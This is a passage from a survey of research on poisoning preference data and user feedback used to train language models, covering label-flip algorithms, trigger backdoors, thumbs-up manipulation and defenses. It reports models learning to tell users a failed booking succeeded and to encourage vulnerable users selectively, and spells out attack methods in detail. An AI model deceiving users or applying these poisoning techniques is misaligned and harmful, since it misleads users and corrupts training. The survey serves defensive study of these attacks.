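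The closest test of a demographic trigger used a dialect. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) poisoned instruction tuning data with prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each paired with an answer that contained a racist stereotype. In instruction tuning, a model learns from example answers; the experiment did not use preference data. Abbas and colleagues then measured the toxicity of two Llama 3.2 models' answers to prompts in AAVE and to the same prompts in Standard American English (SAE).

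| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | 1B model: AAVE | 1B model: SAE | 3B model: AAVE | 3B model: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| About 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| About 4,000 | 40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| About 4,000 | 200 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

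The smaller model's result with 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 is striking, but the larger model trained on the same data produced less toxic answers to AAVE prompts than it had without poison. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but these uneven figures don't support that. A dialect can apparently act as a trigger, but the effect varied greatly between training runs.

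None of these experiments used a personalized reward model, so what follows is inference. Honest data containing a natural trigger can counteract the poison, but a small group supplies little of it. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 honest comparisons, of which 1,000 have prompts in one dialect. Adding 500 false comparisons in that dialect would poison only 0.5% of the dataset but a third of the comparisons in the dialect.

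Personalization could also give the attacker triggers that don't appear in the user's request. If an assistant reads a text profile before answering, a line with the user's age or profession could activate a backdoor in every conversation with that user. The test with years suggests that a model might learn a cutoff, such as an age above which it gives worse answers.

In the reward-feature model, a user's private weights could act as the trigger. Suppose poisoned training changes the shared network so that mentioning a certain brand adds 0.6 to an answer's brevity and subtracts 0.2 from its thoroughness. With the weights from the earlier example, the answer's score rises by 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1 for Ana but by 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0 for Ben. If two answers were otherwise equal, the model would predict a 73% chance that Ana prefers the one with the brand, and a 50% chance that Ben does.

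An operator who searched the prompts for a trigger would find nothing, and testing the model with Ben's weights would reveal no bias. With the average of both users' weights, the brand would add only 0.5 to the score. The operator would therefore need to test the shared network with many sets of weights, including those of small groups.

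## Choosing which preference labels to flip, and training that resists it

An attacker who can only reverse labels, without planting a trigger, has to choose which ones to reverse. RankPoison used a simple rule based on answer length. Other researchers treat the choice as an optimization problem, and their work also lets defenders calculate how much damage a given number of flips can do.

### Flipping labels near a target

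Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied attackers who want a reward model to score one target, such as a product or an answer, above or below everything else. The researchers made the task hard by promoting the item that a clean model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. A promotion attack's success rate is the share of other items that the target outscores afterward.

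They tried two kinds of attack. The gradient-based kind estimates how a small change in each label would alter the trained model's parameters, and therefore the target's score, then flips the labels with the largest effects. This takes too much computation for a large neural network. The rank-by-distance kind doesn't need that estimate. To promote a target, it flips the labels on the pairs whose rejected item most resembles the target, so that the model learns to score similar items higher.

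The table shows the best promotion attack in each setting. The recommendation data came from Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

| Setting | Share of labels flipped | Success rate | Better kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% | Rank-by-distance (the only kind tested) |
| Product recommendation, neural network | 1% / 5% | 60–70% / 100% | Rank-by-distance |
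| Product recommendation, linear model | 10% | 100% | Gradient-based |
| Simulated robot, Hopper | 5% / 10% | Over 60% / about 90% | Gradient-based |
| Simulated robots, Reacher and Walker | 10% | Just over 50% | Gradient-based |
| Atari games | 5% | Up to nearly 50% | About equal |

Neither kind was best everywhere. The 0.3% result is the most extreme, and it comes from a single run. Wu and colleagues attribute it to repetition in the dataset, which has relatively few prompts and answers. Many answers are identical or very similar to the target, so flipping their labels affects the target almost directly. The flipped labels also affected the language model. After RLHF with 1% of labels flipped, it gave a randomly chosen target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% before.

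The reward models' overall accuracy barely fell. Removing outliers or the pairs with the highest loss did little to stop the attacks in most settings. ALIBI, a defense that adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it, worked better on the recommendation data. With 10% of labels flipped, it lowered the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%. It had no effect on the attack on chatbot answers.

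Wu and colleagues also point out that just 70 annotators labeled one large safety dataset, so four dishonest ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it. They recommend hiring more annotators, giving each a small share of the work, and taking a majority vote on each pair. Majority votes suit a shared model, but they would erase the individual differences that a personalized model is supposed to learn.

### Why each flip has a fixed effect

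Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that flipping a preference label has a simple effect when DPO trains a *log-linear* model. Such a model describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns only their weights θ. It gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(θ · features).

For pair i, let v_i be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The difference between the two answers' log-probabilities is then θ · v_i. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(z_i), where

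z_i = β(θ · v_i − b_i)

and b_i is the same difference in log-probabilities under the starting model. The gradient of this loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is

−β(1 − σ(z_i)) v_i.

Flipping the label reverses the signs of both v_i and z_i. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the gradient becomes βσ(z_i) v_i. The change caused by the flip is therefore

βσ(z_i) v_i + β(1 − σ(z_i)) v_i = βv_i.

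The weights θ cancel, so the flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The Bradley–Terry slopes of 0.27 for an honest label and 0.73 for a flipped one likewise add up to 1, whatever the gap between the answers.

This lets the attacker calculate the effect of every flip before training starts. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at weights θ†. Training ends where the total gradient is zero. If the clean data have a total gradient of g† at θ†, the attacker needs a set of pairs for which

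sum of βv_i = −g†.

The attack has become a search for the smallest set of vectors with a given sum.

For example, suppose Ana has compared the short and long answers about the dripping tap, or pairs with the same features, 100 times and chosen the short answer 73 times. The attacker wants the model to predict Ben's choices, so it should predict the short answer only 27% of the time. At weights that predict this, each of the 73 labels for the short answer pulls with a strength of 0.73, and each of the 27 labels for the long answer pulls the other way with a strength of 0.27. The net pull is 73 × 0.73 − 27 × 0.27, or about 46. Each flip reduces this by 1, so the attacker must flip 46 labels. Counting gives the same result, because 73 − 46 = 27. When the pairs differ in many features, counting no longer works and the attacker has to add up vectors instead.

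Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models that put linear weights on fixed features. The reward-feature model fits that description when it learns a new user's private weights, because the shared network is already frozen. However, Yang and colleagues did not test a personalized model. When training also changes the network that computes the features, the effect of each flip changes during training, so a choice of flips made in advance is only approximate.

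### Searching for the right set

Trying every set is impractical, since even 50 pairs have about a quadrillion subsets. Yang and colleagues propose two shortcuts.

The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) builds the set of labels to flip one pair at a time. It picks the pair whose vector lines up best with the required sum, subtracts that vector, and repeats the search with the remainder. It stops when the remainder is small enough or the attacker's budget runs out. It is most reliable when the vectors point in clearly different directions, because near-duplicates are easy to confuse.

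The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) adapts methods for finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Those methods may use a vector several times or a negative number of times, but an attacker can flip each label only once, so BAL-A adds a penalty for large multiples. If the penalty is too weak, the method may return impossible multiples. If it is too strong, the optimal solution is to flip nothing.

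The researchers tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which comes from Reddit. They chose seven of 50 pairs, summed their vectors, and gave the algorithms only that sum. Both algorithms found exactly those seven pairs, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in about 0.0001 seconds. The model trained on the flipped data was about 19 times farther from the clean model than from the intended one.

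The researchers built the target from seven flips, so they knew a seven-flip solution existed. The test shows that the algorithms can find such a solution, but not how many flips an attacker with their own goal would need. The paper shows that if no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g†‖ / (2β) flips, where ‖g†‖ is the length of the required sum.

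Variety in the data can raise that minimum. Ten vectors of length 1 that point the same way have a sum of length 10. If the cosine similarity between any two is at most 0.2, the length of the sum is at most √(10 + 0.2 × 90), or about 5.3.

### Adding false pairs instead

An attacker who can't change existing labels might add new comparisons instead. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many comparisons the attacker needs to add against RLHF and against DPO. They assume the attacker knows every detail of the training process and can write answers whose features differ in whatever way the attack requires.

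For both methods, the number of added pairs that they prove sufficient grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset. Yang and colleagues cite this as proof that an attacker needs that many, but it is an upper bound, so a cleverer attack might need far fewer. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound only for DPO. Leaving out rounding and a small tolerance, it is

added pairs ≥ λd² / 0.2785 − n,

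where n is the number of existing pairs, d is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. With λ = 1 and d = 10, the attacker needs at least 359 − n pairs. With no existing data, that means 359. With 1,000 existing pairs the result is negative, so the bound provides no information. Most preference datasets are larger than that.

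Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the attacker's goal moves farther from the starting model. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is also uninformative when the existing dataset is large.

Even with no existing data, the comparison between RLHF and DPO depends on how the penalties are scaled. If both methods use the same features, RLHF can reach the attacker's goal with reward weights of length βd. With β = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, that length is 1, and four added pairs are enough. DPO needs about 90 times as many, only because the same penalty applies to weights ten times as large.

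### Training without the most influential pairs

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) bases a defense on the constant shift. The defense gives each pair a score s_i = β‖v_i‖, the size of the shift that flipping its label would cause. The score depends on how different the two answers are but not on which one is labeled "preferred", so an attacker who only flips labels can't change it.

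*Trim-K* removes the K highest-scoring pairs and trains on the rest, where K is the largest number of flips the defender wants to withstand. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps every pair but reduces the weights of the top K. The pair ranked r gets a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r) / τ), so the highest-scoring pair counts least, and a larger τ makes the reduction milder. Neither method identifies which labels are false.

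The paper proves a bound on how much the attack and the defense together can change training. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K removed scores, and δ the highest remaining score. For any K flips, the average gradient under Trim-K differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K).

The first term limits the effect of discarding data, and the second limits the effect of flips that survive the trimming.

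Suppose there are 100 pairs and the defender sets K to 5. If the five highest scores are 0.10 each and the next is 0.04, then S = 0.50 and Kδ = 0.20.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of discarding data, at most | (0.20 + 0.50) / 100 | 0.0070 |
| Effect of surviving flips, at most | 0.20 / 95 | 0.0021 |
| Trim-K, total | | 0.0091 |
| Ordinary DPO under attack, at most | 0.50 / 100 | 0.0050 |

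The limit for Trim-K is 82% higher than the limit for a learner with no defense, and other numbers would not make it lower. Five flips can shift an undefended learner's average gradient by at most S / N, and the limit for Trim-K is S / N plus terms that can't be negative. The formula for Soft-Trim-K can't give a limit below S / N either.

The paper also gives a tighter bound, which replaces the first term with the actual effect of discarding the pairs. This effect is small if the model would have learned much the same from the discarded pairs as from the rest. In the example, Trim-K would have the better guarantee if the effect were below 0.0029. But calculating the effect requires the clean labels, which the defender doesn't have.

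The guarantee still has some value because it holds for every possible choice of up to K flips, including those of an adaptive attacker, who would probably flip the highest-scoring pairs that remain. If training also keeps the weights within a limited region, the guarantee extends to the finished model, however long training lasts. It doesn't hold if the attacker flips more than K labels. It also doesn't show that trimming is safer than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rank defenses.

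### How trimming performed

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether trimming helps. Yang and colleagues trained log-linear models on 160,000 SHP pairs and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They flipped random labels, the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, or labels chosen by BMP-A to push the model in the opposite direction from the clean data.

The table shows how far each model's preferences among 100 candidate answers were from those of a model trained on clean data with ordinary DPO, measured by KL divergence. Zero means no difference. The penalty in some rows grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

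| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest scores | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DPO corrected for random errors | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
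| WDPO, designed for changes in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against BMP-A, it did worse than ordinary DPO. Trim-K removed 48,000 pairs, but these included only 42% of the pairs that BMP-A had flipped, so the share of false labels fell from 30% to about 25%. It also discarded nearly 28,000 honest comparisons between very different answers.

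The correction for random errors had the best result against random flips and the worst against BMP-A. It assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which isn't true in a targeted attack. Success against annotators' random mistakes is therefore poor evidence that a method can handle deliberately false labels.

Most of the improvement against BMP-A came from the penalty, which alone lowered the difference from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118. WDPO reached 0.103, but it was almost as far from the clean model when there was no attack. In this experiment WDPO also penalized distance from the starting weights, which limits what a model can learn from honest labels as well as false ones.

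That drawback can outweigh the benefit when the attack flips few labels. In further tests with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, BMP-A flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels. At 5%, every method with the penalty was farther from the clean model than ordinary DPO. On SHP, for example, the differences were 0.030 and 0.015. At 20% and 30%, the methods with the penalty were closer to the clean model than DPO.

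The results in the "no attack" column also depend on the defender knowing there is no attack and setting K to 0. When the defender wrongly prepared for 48,000 flips, Trim-K's difference from the clean model rose from 0 to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K's to 0.007. In another test, BMP-A flipped 20% of the labels, and the researchers chose the K that brought the model closest to the clean one, which a real defender would not have. Without the penalty, trimming nothing was best in 16 of 18 cases.

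None of these experiments involved personalized models, where both parts of the defense could do more harm. Comparisons between very different answers often reveal the most about a person's tastes, and Trim-K removes those first. If a new user's weights start at the average of all users, the penalty would keep someone with unusual tastes closer to that average.

### A rival platform that corrupts every round of training

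Each of these attacks changes a single fixed dataset. But some products retrain repeatedly on their own output. The model generates several pictures or texts, a user picks one, and the developer trains the next version on the picks. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a rival company that hires people to pick badly.

Let r(x) be the score that honest users give output x, q(x) the score that the hired users give it, and φ the share of hired users. If the model shows each user many options, the probability of x in the next version is

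p_next(x) = p(x) · [(1 − φ) · exp(r(x)) / E(exp(r)) + φ · exp(q(x)) / E(exp(q))],

where E is the average over the current model's outputs. Outputs that users pick more often than average become more common in the next round.

Suppose a model initially produces equal numbers of bright and dark pictures. Honest users are three times as likely to pick any given bright picture as any given dark one, and the reverse is true of hired users. The table shows the percentage of bright pictures after each round.

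| Share of hired users | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 20% | 65% | 75% | 82% | 100% |
| 40% | 55% | 59% | 61% | 70% |

When 20% of users are hired, the attack only delays the outcome honest users want. Dark pictures persist in the long run only if more than a quarter of users are hired. That threshold depends on how strong the two groups' preferences are.

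Wei and Zhang prove that honest users' average satisfaction, measured as exp(r), keeps rising if exp(r) and exp(q) have a positive covariance among the model's outputs, meaning that hired users tend to favor the same outputs as honest users. The guarantee doesn't hold when the covariance is negative, but the attack can still fail. In the example with 20% hired users, the covariance is negative and the model still ends up where honest users want it.

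Developers often mix real data into each round to keep a model stable. Wei and Zhang also conclude that this isn't enough to stop the attack, but their theorem shows only that real data don't restore the guarantee when the covariance is negative.

The proposed attack is designed to make the covariance as negative as possible. The rival collects the target model's outputs, asks its own users to compare them, and fits a reward model to their preference labels. It then flips a limited number of those labels so that a second reward model, fitted to the altered labels, disagrees with the first as much as possible. The hired users follow the second model when choosing outputs on the target platform. This assumes that both companies' users have similar tastes, which is plausible for direct competitors.

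In the formula, a hired user who picks dark pictures has the same effect as an honest user who likes them, so a shared model trained to ignore one would also ignore the other. Retraining a fully separate model for each user would avoid this conflict, because hired users could then spoil only their own models.

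## One ordinary user with a thumbs-up button

An ordinary chatbot user has less access than an annotator or a malicious client. The user can only choose the prompt and vote on the reply, and can't submit a false answer as a training example because the model writes every answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could still teach a shared model false facts and bad habits. The attack worked well when the test offered the model a false answer to pick. When the model had to answer in its own words, the attack could make it write insecure code but mostly failed to make it repeat false facts.

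### Making the model write the false answer

Suppose the attacker wants a model to describe an invented animal, the wag, as real. The model will usually say it knows of no such animal when asked what a wag is, so the attacker has no false answer to upvote. The attacker therefore gives the model two sentences, one describing wags and one denying that they exist, and tells it to pick one at random. The attacker gives a thumbs-up if the model picks the false sentence and a thumbs-down if it picks the true one. In a stronger version, the attacker also includes in the prompt the question other people are likely to ask, so that training connects the rewarded sentence with that question.

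A random choice gives the attacker the most training signal per prompt. Let p be the chance that the model gives the false answer. If p is tiny, the attacker rarely sees anything to upvote. If p is close to 1, an upvote has little left to change. When training makes upvoted answers more probable, each upvote pushes the log-odds of the false answer up with a strength of 1 − p. The average push per prompt is therefore

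p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half.

| Chance of the false answer | Upvotes from 100 prompts | Push per upvote | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Downvotes on the true answer add the same totals again.

The log-ratio compares the current model with the starting model, so it is zero for every answer to every prompt when training begins. Hillel and colleagues also argue that their prompts work because the answers start with a log-ratio near zero, where the KTO curve is steep, but this can't be what sets their prompts apart, since it is true of all prompts.

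Models followed the instruction fairly well. GPT-5 returned the false sentence 43% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 47% of the time. Zephyr 7B, the main model in the study, returned it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. At Zephyr's rate, an attacker would need about 300 prompts to collect 200 upvotes on false answers.

### Strong results on multiple choice, weak ones in conversation

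The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A script produced the 200 poisoned examples and their votes, so the experiments measured the effect of such votes once they were in the training data, without testing whether a company would let one account contribute that many.

Besides the invented animal, the attacks promoted false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500. They also promoted insecure code that doesn't check whether a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues tested each model with multiple-choice questions that listed a false and a true option, and with open-ended questions that listed no options.

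| False content | Method | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | No attack | 5% | – |
| Invented animal | Random choice | 51% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal | Random choice plus question | 65% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal | Random choice, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |
| Invented animal | Attacker writes the training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Financial news | No attack | 34% | – |
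| Financial news | Random choice | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Random choice | 53% | 60% |

The invented animal and the false news did not carry over to open-ended answers in any dataset of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples (up to 2,000) were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but no single user could plausibly supply half of a company's feedback.

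The model could learn the false facts. When the attacker could write the training examples, 200 of them led the model to make the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. The difficulty is getting the model to carry what it learns from the attacker's odd prompt over to ordinary questions. One likely reason is that the odd prompt already contains the false sentence, so the upvotes may mostly teach the model to copy it. Multiple-choice questions also contain the false sentence, unlike ordinary questions.

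The result for insecure code fits this explanation, because the attacker's prompt named only the unsafe setting and the model wrote the program itself. Hillel and colleagues offer another reason, which could also be true: it is easier to shift a model toward something it can already do than to override what it has learned with a new claim.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO, although Hillel and colleagues call its effects comparable to those under KTO. It isn't clear whether the 11% reported for DPO is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but either is far below what KTO produced. The researchers tested DPO at only one dataset size and poison share, so DPO may be more resistant, or the attack may need more votes.

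As with many of the earlier attacks, scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

### Whether honest feedback dilutes false votes

Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback for the false financial news and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Millions of honest users may therefore not outvote one dishonest one. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. However, this was a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't show that 100 votes could make a chatbot spread the news in conversation.

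Honest votes counteract false ones only if they concern the same question. In the log-linear model described earlier, each label shifts the weights along the difference between two answers, so comparisons of recipes do almost nothing to offset false votes about the stock market. And if training goes through the data once, it uses each false example once, however many honest examples there are.

As in the earlier dialect example, a few false votes can make up a large share of the votes on a narrow topic, such as one stock index. If an attacker wanted to make all answers shorter, the false votes would compete with most of the honest ones, because people's votes nearly always reflect length to some degree. Dilution by honest votes should therefore protect a model's general habits better than its knowledge of obscure facts.

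*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides broader evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. In its main experiments, models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters learned to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

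The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success. But none of the clean examples contained the trigger, so none contradicted the poisoned ones. The attackers also supplied example texts rather than votes. In a related test, training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor.

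*PoisonBench* appears to conflict with this, since its log-linear formula relates an attack's success to the share of poisoned examples. But Fu and colleagues varied that share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples rose too, and their results can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make poison stronger. They instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none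 of anyone else's. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect.

The result also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. In another experiment, Michael asked for the name of a bird and received a 19th-century name that is no longer used. After training on 600 such examples, 8% of the model's answers to Michael's other questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised this to 72%.

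Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between poisoned and clean examples. If every example contains both the task and the name Michael, the model can learn to link the odd behavior to the task. Clean examples of the same task lack that behavior, so they teach the model to link it to the name instead. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples, and it weakened when they added unrelated data. In a dataset of 30,000 lists, it was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all or none were.

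These experiments used small models and example answers, so applying them to votes takes some guesswork. Contrast could help or hinder an attacker. The instruction to choose at random distinguishes the poison in *LLM Hypnosis*. Honest votes on similar questions might teach the model to make the false claim only after that instruction, which ordinary users never give. But if the trigger is a line in one user's profile, other people's honest votes might strengthen the backdoor, as other users' lists did in Michael's case. An operator who tested a suspicious batch of feedback by training on it alone could miss such a backdoor.

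### How OpenAI and Meta use ratings

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, published a few days later, explains why OpenAI released the update. The model generally did well on standard tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' response.

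The user trial was a poor check on this error because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and similar ratings had helped train the model. A model that has learned to please raters should do well in such a trial. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when user trials look good. These measures could catch a general change in tone, but they would probably miss a false claim about one obscure topic that few testers would ask about.

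*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct use of ratings at Meta, where a reward model predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will put a heart on an answer. Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This rarity gives a dishonest user more influence, because someone who puts hearts on 100 answers supplies as many as ordinary users do over about 100,000 messages.

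Han and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback is "occasionally adversarial". Filtering out examples that could make the model less safe helped only slightly, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward that penalizes dangerous answers. A false claim about the stock market isn't dangerous in that sense, so the reward might not penalize it.

Training on hearts had side effects even when users gave them honestly. In a test with real users, the model trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the model trained without them. But its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often put hearts on farewells, and the model had begun to end conversations early. A smaller weight produced 9.7% more hearts and lowered helpfulness by only 4%. Limiting the weight of user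 ratings should also limit the damage from false ones.

Another Meta team gave user ratings a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The team also predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used these predictions only to help choose example answers for training. They consider it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

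Before training, Nie and colleagues also remove prompts that closely resemble one another and limit each character to 3% of the conversations. Removing similar prompts would probably delete much of a campaign that repeats one template, but an attacker can vary the wording. Hillel and colleagues found that using several wordings worked at least as well as using one.

A company can also judge each user's whole record, as Ju, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They simulated users who labeled messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier on the labels. Half the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The table shows the classifier's error rate with these trolls and with another kind, who submitted only unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

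| Data removed before training | Trolls who give wrong labels | Trolls who mark only unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious examples | 12% | 28% |
| All the trolls' false examples (an ideal case) | 8% | 5% |

Judging both users and examples worked best against the first kind of troll. Against the second, every kind of removal made the classifier worse than no filtering. Someone who upvotes only false answers resembles the second kind, because all their feedback marks bad content as good. The simulation was small, with about ten messages per user, and a longer record might make such a person easier to spot. An attacker could respond by spreading votes over several fake accounts.

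### Manipulation without an attacker

Training on user ratings can teach a model to mislead people even when nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in repeated rounds of KTO. In one scenario, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error hidden from them. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

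In another scenario, users told the model about a temptation, such as drug use. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a few gave them for encouragement to give in. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, with a type of person as the trigger.

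Another language model simulated the users, so these results don't show how many real people would reward such behavior. They do suggest that a small group's ratings can shape how a shared model treats that group, despite the majority's ratings. An attacker could try to exploit this by imitating the group and voting for harmful answers.

Williams and colleagues then let an outside judge veto harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user had given. GPT-4o-mini played this judge in place of human annotators. The researchers tried four versions:

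- a general instruction to look for harmful behavior
- a written set of principles
- a five-point scale of harm, with a low threshold for removal
- the general instruction, with the vetoed answers used as negative examples

The vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was best in every scenario. In the booking scenario, they stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which the judge was less likely to flag as harmful. In the scenario about temptations, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but borderline ones passed, and the model still learned from them to encourage harmful behavior.

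Adding safety examples worked even less well. In the temptation scenario, they had little effect on the harmful behavior even when they made up 75% of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer might have concluded the problem was solved.

A judge that looks for harm also offers limited protection against deliberately false votes. It could reject a vote for dangerous advice, but it could reject a vote for false news only if it could detect that the news was false.

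Williams and colleagues expected these problems to get worse if each user had a separate adapter. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested such a design with small language models that shopped online for one simulated user. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. A second small model read the user's reactions to judge which attempts the user seemed to approve of. Each night, the system retrained the first model's adapter on those attempts.

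One version of this second model classified polite thanks as approval, so when a user thanked the assistant for trying and gave up, the failed attempt counted as a success. Three of the five assistants trained this way collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five assistants trained with it performed about as well as assistants trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had declined.

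Reading users' reactions correctly didn't help when they were mistaken. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that customers had thanked it for. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping test, assistants that learned from a larger share of failed attempts ended up performing worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

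Kongsilp's simulated users were polite or uninformed, not malicious. But someone who got into a user's account on the first day could deliberately praise failed attempts. In a shared model, other users' votes on similar tasks could offset this praise, but in an adapter trained on one person's reactions, only that person's later reactions could.

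## Rigged votes on public AI rankings

Arena, a public site where visitors compare two answers, turns their votes into a ranking of AI models. It fits one Bradley–Terry score to each model, which makes the ranking a very simple shared preference model. Researchers can rebuild the ranking offline from past votes, which has let them estimate how many votes an attack would need and how much it would cost.

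A high rank is good advertising, and some people bet on the ranking. Mousterou (2025) described a bet on the prediction market Polymarket about which company would lead the ranking at the end of January 2025. To keep votes fair, Arena hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, so an attacker who wants to promote one model must find out which model wrote which answer.

### Recognizing an anonymous model

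Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers on an attack in which the attacker identifies the model behind an answer, then votes for or against it. Asking a model what it is usually reveals its family but not its version, and Arena discards votes when an answer names the model.

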